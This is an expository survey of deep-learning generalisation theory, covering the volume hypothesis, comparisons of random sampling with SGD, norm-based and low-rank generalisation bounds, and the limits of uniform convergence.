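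Many different weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, if a model predicts a × b × x, where a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, five of the nine settings give the function 0, two give x and two give −x. With a third factor, 19 of the 27 settings give 0 and only four give x. So drawing weights uniformly is very different from drawing functions uniformly.

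*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs allow 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can represent almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion random draws, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of all draws.

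The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as its list of 128 outputs and measured how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list. Every high-probability function was easy to compress. This agrees with a general limit from information theory,

probability of a function ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where K is the function's complexity and a and b are constants of the network. The formula puts a ceiling on how common a complicated function can be, but it doesn't prove that simple functions are common. The evidence for that comes from the sampling, which gave a similar pattern for a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR10 images.

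Weakening a network's preference for simple functions makes it generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues showed this in 2025 by moving their networks into a more "chaotic" regime, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026).

### The counting argument

A counting argument turns this uneven map into a guarantee about test error. Suppose a randomly drawn network computes the true function exactly with probability p. The true function fits any training set, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average to find a network that fits. In effect, it chooses among about 1/p candidates, all drawn without looking at the data.

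A candidate that is wrong on a share ε of new examples fits n training examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The expected number of such false fits among 1/p candidates is therefore at most

e^(−εn) / p,

and this is small once n is comfortably larger than ln(1/p)/ε. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a precise version, in which the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if n exceeds

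(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

If the probability p that randomly sampled weights fit the training data is one in a million, about 500 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. The number of weights matters only through its effect on p.

Buzaglo and colleagues then bounded p for the case where a narrow network could have produced the labels. Suppose each weight can take 256 values, including zero, and a network with 100 inputs and 5 hidden neurons computes the true function. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons and no biases has 101,000 weights. It computes the same function if five of its hidden neurons copy the narrow network and the outgoing weights of the other 995 are zero. That fixes only 1,500 weights, and the other 99,500 can take any values. For an error below 10%, the formula then gives a requirement of about 83,000 examples, compared with 5.6 million if every weight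 had to match.

Nobody could run this search, because it might take 256^1,500 draws. The theorem shows that good solutions outnumber bad ones, but not how to reach them.

The argument also passes the random-label test, which limits based on capacity fail. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related theorem that depends on the probability that a random draw fits the training labels. If that probability is 2^(−n) for n random two-class labels, the theorem limits the expected error to about 50%, which is chance level. A random draw is more likely to fit orderly labels, so their limit is lower.

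Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this theorem to real networks by assuming that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. This assumption is the part of the volume hypothesis most open to challenge.

### Comparing SGD with random draws, function by function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks with SGD on the same two-class task. They recorded how each network labelled a fixed set of test examples and treated networks that gave identical labels as having learned the same function. They then compared how often SGD found each function with how often random draws that fit the training data would find it.

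The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images and film reviews. Functions that fitted the same training set differed in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few most likely ones, which also had low error. Changing the batch size, or switching from SGD to Adam or another optimiser, had small but measurable effects.

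This strongly supports the volume hypothesis, but Mingard and colleagues couldn't draw enough random networks to measure the second probability directly. They estimated it with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide. A Gaussian process also has fixed features, like a network in the lazy regime, so the comparison can't show what happens when random draws include features suited to the task. When probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, two methods can also correlate very well and still differ by a factor of ten on the functions that determine test accuracy.

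### Guess and check with up to 32 examples

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess and check on actual networks. They used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 examples. A function that labels examples by coin toss fits all 32 only once in 4.3 billion tries on average, and each additional example doubles that number.

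The network could also fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, but guess and check didn't find such solutions. The networks it found did much better than linear models and, in Chiang and colleagues' comparison, about as well as networks trained with SGD.

Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks within narrow bands of loss. A ReLU network can lower its loss by scaling up its weights without changing any of its predictions, so they divided out the size of the weights before measuring the loss. They report that without matching by loss, SGD did much better than random sampling, because most random draws that fit the data have a high loss.

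Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found two problems with it. The first was that SGD had also been initialised with weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are large enough that the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network fits the data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to the examples. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and compared their average test accuracy with that of 2,000 random networks that fitted the same images.

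| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard (Kaiming) initialisation | 96.3% |

Guess and check doesn't benefit from the change, since rescaling leaves its predictions unchanged.

The second problem was how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss. They divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This norm grows with the rank of a matrix even if the matrix doesn't stretch anything further. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix leaves every input unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 10. Networks of different widths therefore aren't comparable at the same rescaled loss. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, wider random networks did worse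 at a given loss, whereas Chiang and colleagues had found that they did better.

The volume hypothesis is a claim about all the weights that fit the data, so the average taken without matching by loss is the fairer test of it. Matching by loss removes part of the optimiser's contribution, because SGD reaches a low loss with modest weights, and so a wide margin, which random draws rarely do.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Making them wider improved SGD but left guess and check almost unchanged, and it didn't alter the chance that a random draw fits the data, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Guess and check did worse with deeper networks, and SGD either did worse too or stayed the same, so that effect probably came from the architecture. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth generally hurts, since deep networks do well with more data. They also started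 SGD from random networks that already fitted the training set, and further training improved nearly all of them.

### Measuring volumes without guessing

Guessing weights at random is not feasible with larger training sets, but a method from physics avoids this problem. Physicists estimate how many microscopic arrangements of a material have the same energy, and the logarithm of that number is the entropy. For a network, the entropy at a given training loss and test accuracy is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce them.

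Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used random sampling on a toy task with points on spirals. Most of the weight settings with very low training loss had high test accuracy, especially in deeper networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the idea to four tasks. At low training loss, the settings that together took up the most volume in weight space predicted new data as well as networks trained with SGD, and often better. This advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000.

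This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they measured volumes at 30, 300 and 600 training examples. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The base network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks, and the task is to count how many fit the training set at each test accuracy.

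The Wang-Landau algorithm does this without visiting them all. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 networks have 30% test accuracy and one has 90%. A random walk among them would spend nearly all its time in the large group. If each group repels the walk more strongly the more often the walk has been there, the time eventually evens out. The repulsion this takes shows the relative sizes of the groups, here 999 to 1. The steps are:

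1. Start with the same size estimate for every group, where a group is a combination of training and test accuracy.
2. Flip a few random weights and compute the network's new accuracies.
3. Move to the new network with probability (estimate for the old group) / (estimate for the new group), or with certainty if this exceeds 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current group by a factor above 1.
5. Once all groups have had about equally many visits, reduce the factor to its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

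Several walks ran in parallel over different but overlapping ranges of accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

A network drawn at random from those that fit every training example would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the most common value, because the number of networks falls steeply on either side of it. The table compares this value with the test accuracy from full-batch gradient descent, for the base network.

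| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The difference shrinks as the data grow, and wider and deeper networks mostly showed the same trend. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes the main influence as examples accumulate. The peak also became sharper with more data, which fits a finding by Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They expect the volume around a given solution to shrink as examples are added, because previously harmless changes to the weights now raise the loss.

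Gradient training made fewer errors than random sampling in every case, but how its lead changed with more examples depends on the measure. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, but the results don't show that the gap closes.

Data size can't fully explain the conflict between the two studies. Yang and colleagues used training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples. Their MNIST set had 250, fewer than the 300 at which Pakman and colleagues still found a gap of nearly 17 points. Another difference is that Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network that classified the training set correctly, however narrowly. Chiang and colleagues had found that random networks with lower loss generalise better, so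 this difference alone could make Yang and colleagues' results more favourable to the hypothesis. The restriction to weights of +1 and −1 may also matter.

### Two theorems with opposite answers

Alexander and colleagues studied the question in matrix sensing with a low-rank true matrix, using matrix factorisation, where it has an exact answer. Guess and check draws random factors until their product matches the measurements to within a fixed tolerance. Two theorems describe what happens as the product gets wider or deeper.

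| | Wider factors | More factors |
|---|---|---|
| Result for guess and check | Falls to chance | Becomes nearly perfect |
| Rate | Difference from chance of order 1/√width | Probability of failure of order 1/depth |
| Function between the factors | Linear, tanh, or another with f(−x) = −f(x) | Linear only |
| True matrix | Any low rank | Rank 1, with norm 1 |
| Measurements | Any | Well spread (restricted isometry) for matrices of rank up to 2 |
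| Random weights | Gaussian, scaled to the width | Gaussian, then rescaled so that the product has norm 1 |

Here "chance" means the result of drawing one set of weights without using the data. The 1/√width rate requires Gaussian weights, but the limit holds for a broad class of symmetric distributions.

The proof for width rests on the central limit theorem. Each entry of a two-factor product is a sum with one term per column of the factors. With one column, the product has rank 1, and three entries of a 2 × 2 rank-1 matrix normally determine the fourth. With many columns, the sums behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so matching the measured entries gives almost no information about the rest of the matrix. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that gradient descent does recover the true matrix in the two-factor linear case, so the optimiser is provably necessary here.

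This is consistent with Buzaglo and colleagues' result, because their guarantee also weakens with width. In the example with 100 inputs, most of the 1,500 fixed weights are zeros that switch off unused neurons. Increasing the number of hidden neurons from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of examples required from 83,000 to about 5.6 million. If the width keeps growing while the number of examples stays the same, the result eventually no longer guarantees any generalisation.

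The proof for depth uses the fact that the singular values of a product of random matrices spread further apart as more matrices are multiplied. For 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller typically doubles with each factor, so it is about 1,000 after ten factors. The product is then almost rank 1 whatever the data are. If it also matches the measurements of a true matrix of rank 1, the restricted isometry property implies that the two are close.

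Singular values separate much more slowly in wide matrices. For 100 × 100 matrices, the ratio of the two largest grows by only about 0.5% per factor, so it takes well over 1,000 factors for the ratio to reach 1,000. The outcome therefore depends on how depth compares with width. The second theorem is narrow because it assumes that the true matrix has rank 1, as very deep random products nearly do. It gives no guarantee for a true matrix of rank 3, which such products would rarely come close to.

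Neither theorem gives its constants, so the width or depth at which the guarantees take effect is unknown. The first also keeps the tolerance on training error fixed as the width grows, so it does not show whether guess and check would generalise with a stricter tolerance. In Alexander and colleagues' experiments, guess and check followed the predicted trends with linear and tanh activation functions, and with leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers.

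### The volume around a single trained network

For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around a single solution. They start from a trained network and move its weights in random directions until its outputs change by more than a small threshold. They use the distances to estimate the volume, which they express as the probability that a random initialisation would land in that region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

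Estimates like this are difficult because the volume depends on each distance raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, going 1% further in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10^134,000. The few directions in which the region extends unusually far therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by sampling more in directions where the loss is flat, which raises the estimates, but they don't know how close the results are to the true volume.

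They also "poisoned" an image classifier by training it to fit the CIFAR10 training set and do badly on a separate set of images. Early in training, the poisoned network had a larger local volume than the normal network. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Fan and colleagues also report much smaller volumes for poisoned networks. The volume hypothesis predicts this, but the evidence is indirect, because the total volume of bad solutions depends on how many there are as well as on the size of each, and measurements around single networks give only the size.

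Scherlis and Belrose think that the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples every fitting solution in proportion to its volume, is probably false for real networks. Near a minimum, gradient descent converges much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so the weights don't spread out evenly. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending in a region is roughly proportional to the region's total volume. They also suggest that Adam may generalise less well than SGD because it partly undoes the uneven map from weights to functions, which would reduce the advantage of simple functions.

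### What is left for the optimiser

Random guessing would score 10% on MNIST. In Pakman and colleagues' base network, with 600 training examples, randomly sampled weights that fit the data score 75%, and gradient training adds another 13.5 points. The architecture and the data therefore account for more than four fifths of the improvement over guessing, compared with less than two fifths at 30 examples. This suggests that most of the ability to generalise does not depend on the choice of optimiser, at least in small networks with a few hundred examples, although gradient training more than halves the remaining error.

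How this division changes with training sets of ordinary size is unknown. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, Pakman and colleagues 600, and Yang and colleagues 2,500, while the full CIFAR10 training set has 50,000. The effect of width is also unsettled. As width increased, random sampling generalised slightly better in Pakman and colleagues' networks and hardly any better in Peleg and Hein's, but it lost all ability to generalise in wide matrix factorisation.

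Differences between optimisers are also hard to explain by volume. In Dragutinović and colleagues' linear network, SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data, but only SGD generalised well. The volumes were the same for both optimisers, so they can't explain the difference.

Gradient-based training sometimes delays generalisation by getting stuck in solutions that don't generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this with cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. A sampling method guided by volume in parameter space avoids the delay. The solutions it finds have large weights, which is further evidence that small weights aren't necessary for generalisation.

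Low rank doesn't seem to be necessary for generalisation. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic with networks sampled from high-volume regions. Both generalised perfectly, but the sampled networks had a clearly higher effective rank. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

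Pakman and colleagues think volume is not enough to explain generalisation, and prefer to start from the bias towards simple functions. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so the claim that good solutions fill most of the space comes close to restating that networks generalise. Researchers can define and measure the bias towards simple functions without a test set.

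## Guarantees based on the size of the weights

A numerical guarantee of good performance needs a measure of simplicity that we can compute from the trained network without a test set. One long-standing candidate is the size of the weights. Most bounds of this kind use uniform convergence, which means proving that training error and test error are close for every function in a family at once, and therefore for whichever function training produces. A richer family gives a weaker guarantee, so theorists look for a small family that still contains the trained network.

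### Fitting coin tosses

Rademacher complexity measures how rich a family of functions is on a given set of n inputs:

1. Toss a coin for each input and write down +1 or −1.
2. Find the function in the family whose outputs match these signs best, scored by the average of sign × output.
3. Repeat with new tosses and average the scores.

A family that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 scores 1. A single function scores 0 on average, because the random signs are independent of its outputs. A family of two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, scores about 0.08 on 100 inputs, because the random signs rarely split exactly evenly.

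The generalisation gap is roughly the average loss on a second sample of n examples from the same source minus the average loss on the training sample. Swapping two examples between the samples flips the sign of the difference between their losses, and either arrangement is equally likely. A large gap is therefore possible only if some function in the family can match random signs well.

The bounds below also use the margin of an example, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a standard result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family satisfies

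test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2 × (Rademacher complexity) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, the last term is only about 2 percentage points. The complexity is measured on the margins after dividing them by γ and clipping them to between 0 and 1. Without this division, the size of the weights would mean little, because scaling up the weights raises the margins without changing any prediction.

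The random-label experiment rules out taking all networks of a given shape as the family. That family's complexity is close to the maximum, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it allows an error rate no better than guessing.

Linear models show how a limit on size helps. Suppose the family contains every linear model whose weight vector has length at most M, and no input is longer than B. The best match for a set of signs points along the sum of the signed inputs. If the inputs are perpendicular and all have length B, that sum has length B√n, so the complexity is

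MB/√n.

The complexity doesn't depend on the number of weights. With M = 10, B = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.1 whether the model has a hundred weights or a billion.

### Three bounds for deep networks

Extending this result to many layers takes a few more symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L, h | Number of layers, and width of the widest layer |
| W_ℓ, Z_ℓ | Weight matrix of layer ℓ after training, and a reference matrix fixed in advance, usually its starting value |
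| ‖W‖ | Spectral norm: the largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch an input |
| ‖W‖_F | Frobenius norm: the square root of the sum of the squared singular values |
| ‖W‖₂,₁ | The lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors, added up over the layer |

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, proved that for ReLU networks

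complexity ≤ B × (√(2 ln 2 × L) + 1) × ‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_L‖_F / √n.

The proof removes one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the bound on complexity by the layer's Frobenius norm, and its ReLU multiplies it by a further 2, so earlier bounds for L layers contained a factor of 2^L. Golowich and colleagues remove the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end, which replaces 2^L with a multiple of L. They then reduce this to a factor that grows as √L. For five layers, the factor falls from 32 to 3.6.

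Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, multiply only the spectral norms across layers. Apart from constants, logarithms and a small term for the confidence level, their limit on the gap between test error and training margin error is

(B/γ) × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × L × √(h × sum over layers of ‖W_ℓ − Z_ℓ‖_F² / ‖W_ℓ‖²) / √n.

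They stated the bound with the whole matrix W_ℓ. Bartlett and colleagues give the version shown here, which measures distance from the starting weights. The proof depends on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the outputs change by more than a fraction of the margin. It uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which grows as the trained weights move further from a prior distribution fixed before seeing the data. The more noise the network tolerates, the less precisely its weights need to be specified and the smaller the bound.

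Bartlett and colleagues' own bound has the same product but a different second factor:

(B/γ) × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × (sum over layers of (‖W_ℓ − Z_ℓ‖₂,₁ / ‖W_ℓ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2) / √n.

Up to logarithmic factors, this bound is never worse than that of Neyshabur and colleagues, and the two agree when all neurons in a layer have incoming weight vectors of equal length. In that case, ‖W‖₂,₁ is √h times the Frobenius norm for a layer of h neurons, so the bound still depends indirectly on width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) criticises norms of this type because they can exceed the Frobenius norm by an arbitrarily large factor as matrices grow.

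### What the norms cost

Suppose each layer has rank r and all its non-zero singular values equal 1, so that no layer stretches its input. Each Frobenius norm is then √r. The number of examples that Golowich and colleagues' bound requires grows with the square of the product of these norms, which is

r^L.

With rank 10, this is 100,000 for five layers and 10 billion for ten. The remaining factors increase the number of examples needed further. For the five-layer network with inputs of length 1, the formula gives a complexity of 0.05 only after about 530 million examples.

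Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded product of norms is quite restrictive in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in each of L layers gives a factor of 2^L. They proved another bound with no explicit dependence on depth, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. They also showed that some product of norms is generally unavoidable in bounds of this type, and that spectral norms alone can't remove the dependence on width. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines their main result by using both the Frobenius and spectral norms of each layer, which helps when the two differ.

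When the reference matrix is zero, the ratio ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖² in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound is the stable rank that Gowda and Mittal measured. Neyshabur and colleagues calculated that their bound can improve on counting weights only if the stable rank is well below h/L, even when the product of spectral norms is as small as it can usefully be. For five layers of width 1,000, h/L is 200. Random matrices with no structure don't meet this condition, so a useful guarantee of this kind needs the low effective rank that training sometimes produces.

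Bartlett and colleagues tested whether their bound ranks tasks by difficulty, and did not compute a guarantee from it. They trained a version of AlexNet with plain SGD on true and on random labels. The product of spectral norms followed the generalisation gap closely, but kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random CIFAR10 labels, but after division by the complexity term, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. By this measure, MNIST was easier than CIFAR10, and CIFAR100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference.

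So the bound changes depending on whether a network has learned or memorised, unlike a limit based on the network's shape. But it assumes large margins without explaining them, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether SGD finds large-margin networks in general.

### Counting directions instead of weights

Weight decay acts as a penalty on rank in deep linear networks. Ledent and colleagues turned low rank into a bound on test error. For a linear network with d inputs, C classes and layers of spectral norm 1, the number of examples required scales as

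(d + C) × (‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²) / L.

In a deep network, weight decay can bring this sum, divided by L, close to the rank of the whole network. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image and ten classes, a rank of 5 gives 5 × (784 + 10) = 3,970, compared with 7,840 entries in the full matrix.

For non-linear networks, they split each weight matrix in two:

1. Choose a threshold, and separate the singular values above it from those below it.
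2. The part above the threshold has low rank. A matrix of rank r with h rows and h columns takes only about 2hr numbers to write down, so count those numbers.
3. The part below the threshold may have hundreds of directions, but all its singular values are small. Measure it by its Frobenius norm, as the older bounds do.
4. Choose the threshold that makes the total smallest.

For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01 has rank 1,000. With a threshold of 0.1, only the ten larger singular values count, and describing that part of the matrix takes about 20,000 numbers instead of a million. The remainder has a squared Frobenius norm of about 0.1, out of a total of 10.1.

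"Counting" here means replacing each matrix by the nearest one on a finite list that is fine enough that the network's outputs hardly change. The logarithm of the list's length then limits the Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and colleagues also use such lists. The error from replacing one layer's matrix can grow as it passes through later layers, so the spectral norms appear in the bound again.

The result contains a number p between 0 and 2, which anyone can choose after training, even separately for each layer. If p is the same throughout, then apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms,

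gap ≤ √(L/n × sum over layers of S^(2p/(p+2)) × R_ℓ^(2/(p+2)) × w_ℓ^(1 + p/(p+2))).

Here w_ℓ is the number of inputs to layer ℓ plus the number of outputs. S combines all the scale terms and equals L × (2/γ) × B × the product of the spectral norms. R_ℓ is a soft version of the rank, given by the sum of p-th powers in the Schatten quasi-norm after dividing the singular values by the largest. At p = 0, R_ℓ equals the rank and S has no effect. Larger values of p discount the small singular values but make the bound more sensitive to scale.

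The table applies the formula to one layer of the example. With five layers, a margin of 1 and inputs of length 1, S is 10 if all spectral norms are 1, and about 1,000 if they are all 2.5.

| p | Soft rank | Layer's term, S = 10 | Layer's term, S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 0.5 | 109 | 1.0 million | 6.2 million |
| 1 | 19.9 | 0.9 million | 18.5 million |
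| 2 | 10.1 | 2.8 million | 284 million |

Approximate low rank improves the bound only if the layers stretch their inputs very little. Otherwise the best choice is p = 0, and then only singular values that are exactly zero help. If the 990 small singular values were zero, the term at p = 0 would be 20,000.

With exact rank r in every layer, the number of examples required is of order

h × r × L²,

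compared with h² × L² for counting all the weights. For h = 1,000, r = 10 and L = 5, that is 250,000 against 25 million. The next table sets this beside the older bounds for the same network, with non-zero singular values, margin and input length all equal to 1, neurons of equal size, and reference matrices of zero. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Examples required | 5 layers | 10 layers |
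|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues | L × r^L | 500,000 | 100 billion |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | h × r × L³ | 1.25 million | 10 million |
| Bartlett and colleagues | h × r × L³ | 1.25 million | 10 million |
| Counting all weights | h² × L² | 25 million | 100 million |
| Ledent and colleagues | h × r × L² | 250,000 | 1 million |

Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio published another low-rank bound in 2025. Ledent and colleagues point out that it contains a constant of at least 11 raised to the power L, the number of layers. For five layers, this factor multiplies the limit on the gap by at least 160,000. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a better proof could remove the factor.

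### The evaluation on MNIST and CIFAR10

Ledent and colleagues compared the bounds on trained networks. For MNIST they used networks with three hidden layers of 300 to 700 neurons. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each hidden layer and chose the strongest weight decay that still gave at least 90% accuracy. Accuracy and the generalisation gap hardly changed as the networks became wider. Ledent and colleagues' bounds rose with width, but more slowly than the others. The closest competitor was a bound based on the number of weights.

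For CIFAR10, they trained networks with three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones, and held all spectral norms at 1. With moderate values of p, their bounds grew in step with the weight count between widths 100 and 300, stayed roughly flat up to 700, and rose again beyond 800. The test error also stayed fairly flat over the middle range, while the weight-counting bound kept growing. The best p was often 0 for the convolutional layers and larger for the fully connected ones, which were closer to low rank.

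These comparisons show only how the bounds change with width, because the plots leave out all constants and logarithms. A bound on the gap is informative only if it is below 1. Ledent and colleagues say their bounds are vacuous for large networks, and the same is true of the bounds for the five-layer example. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the leading term √(250,000/60,000) is already about 2, and the constants and logarithms of the full theorem raise the bound to roughly 80,000.

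The theorem also requires the weight matrices to have low rank, whereas much of the research on low rank in trained networks concerns the activations. Ledent and colleagues think a bound based on the activations could be tighter but would need a much harder proof. The networks they tested had extra linear layers or constrained norms, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary training.

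### Bounds that get worse with more data

A bound that is far too large can still be informative if it rises and falls with the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the norm-based bounds do not even do this. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using SGD with one example per step. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

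| Quantity | Dependence on n | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | Falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance from the starting weights | At least n^0.4 | Grows by a factor of 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | n | Grows by a factor of 10 |
| Bounds of Neyshabur, Bartlett and colleagues | At least n^0.68 | Grow by a factor of 4.8 |
| Bound that counts weights | n^(−0.5) | Falls by a factor of 3.2 |

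All these bounds divide by √n, where n is the number of training examples, but the norms in their numerators grow faster than √n. Replacing the weight count with norms made the bounds depend less on width, but in this experiment it also made them grow with more data instead of shrinking.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried to repair these bounds by measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights. That can't work if networks trained on different data end up far from one another. They trained two networks from the same starting weights on independent training sets, and the distance between the networks also grew with the size of the training sets. The bounds improved with larger batches.

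*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a simpler cause, that the network's margins are unusual only near the training examples. The experiments gave no strong evidence for this, so attention turned to uniform convergence itself.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment did not rule out a useful uniform convergence bound for a smaller family containing only the functions that gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which even the smallest such family gives a useless bound, although the classifier is linear and almost always right.

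Each input consists of a signal and noise. The signal is a vector of a few numbers that points one way for class +1 and the opposite way for class −1. The noise is a vector of D random Gaussian numbers, and its length is about 5.7 whatever D is. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which adds label × input to the weights. The learned weights therefore contain the signal direction plus the sum of all the training examples' noise.

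Take 1,000 training examples and D = 1,000,000. A positive score means a correct classification.

| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | About 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The noise accumulated in the weights is nearly perpendicular to new inputs, so the classifier makes only about 4 errors in 100,000 on them. The weights also store each training example's own noise, which adds 32 to that example's score. Reversing the noise in the example changes this contribution to −32, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

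Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as likely to occur as the original. The classifier trained on the original set has a test error near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed set. Uniform convergence requires training and test error to be close for every classifier in the family on every dataset, apart from a small share δ of datasets. Excluding the reversed set doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every dataset is the reversed version of another. If δ is at most a quarter, at least half of all datasets remain together with their reversed versions. Any uniform convergence bound must therefore be close to 100%, even for a family that contains only classifiers with near-zero test error.

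The ordinary norm bound fails in the same way. The weight vector has a length of about 6√n and the margin is about 36, so MB/(γ√n) is about 0.94 however many examples there are. Low rank doesn't help either, because the weights form a matrix with a single row. Its rank is already 1, and it still has about a million entries for 1,000 examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter saw similar behaviour in a ReLU network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden neurons on n examples, with n between 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell as n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of these points, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point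 and included the nearest point on the other sphere. This part of the argument is based on experiment, because nobody has a formula for what the network learns.

### Ways around the construction

The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from test error in either direction. In the example, the bounds fail because of a classifier that does well on new data and badly on one particular dataset, whereas a guarantee only needs to rule out a classifier that does well on its training data and badly on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result would not cover a truly one-sided bound, but they know of no simple way to make the standard tools one-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

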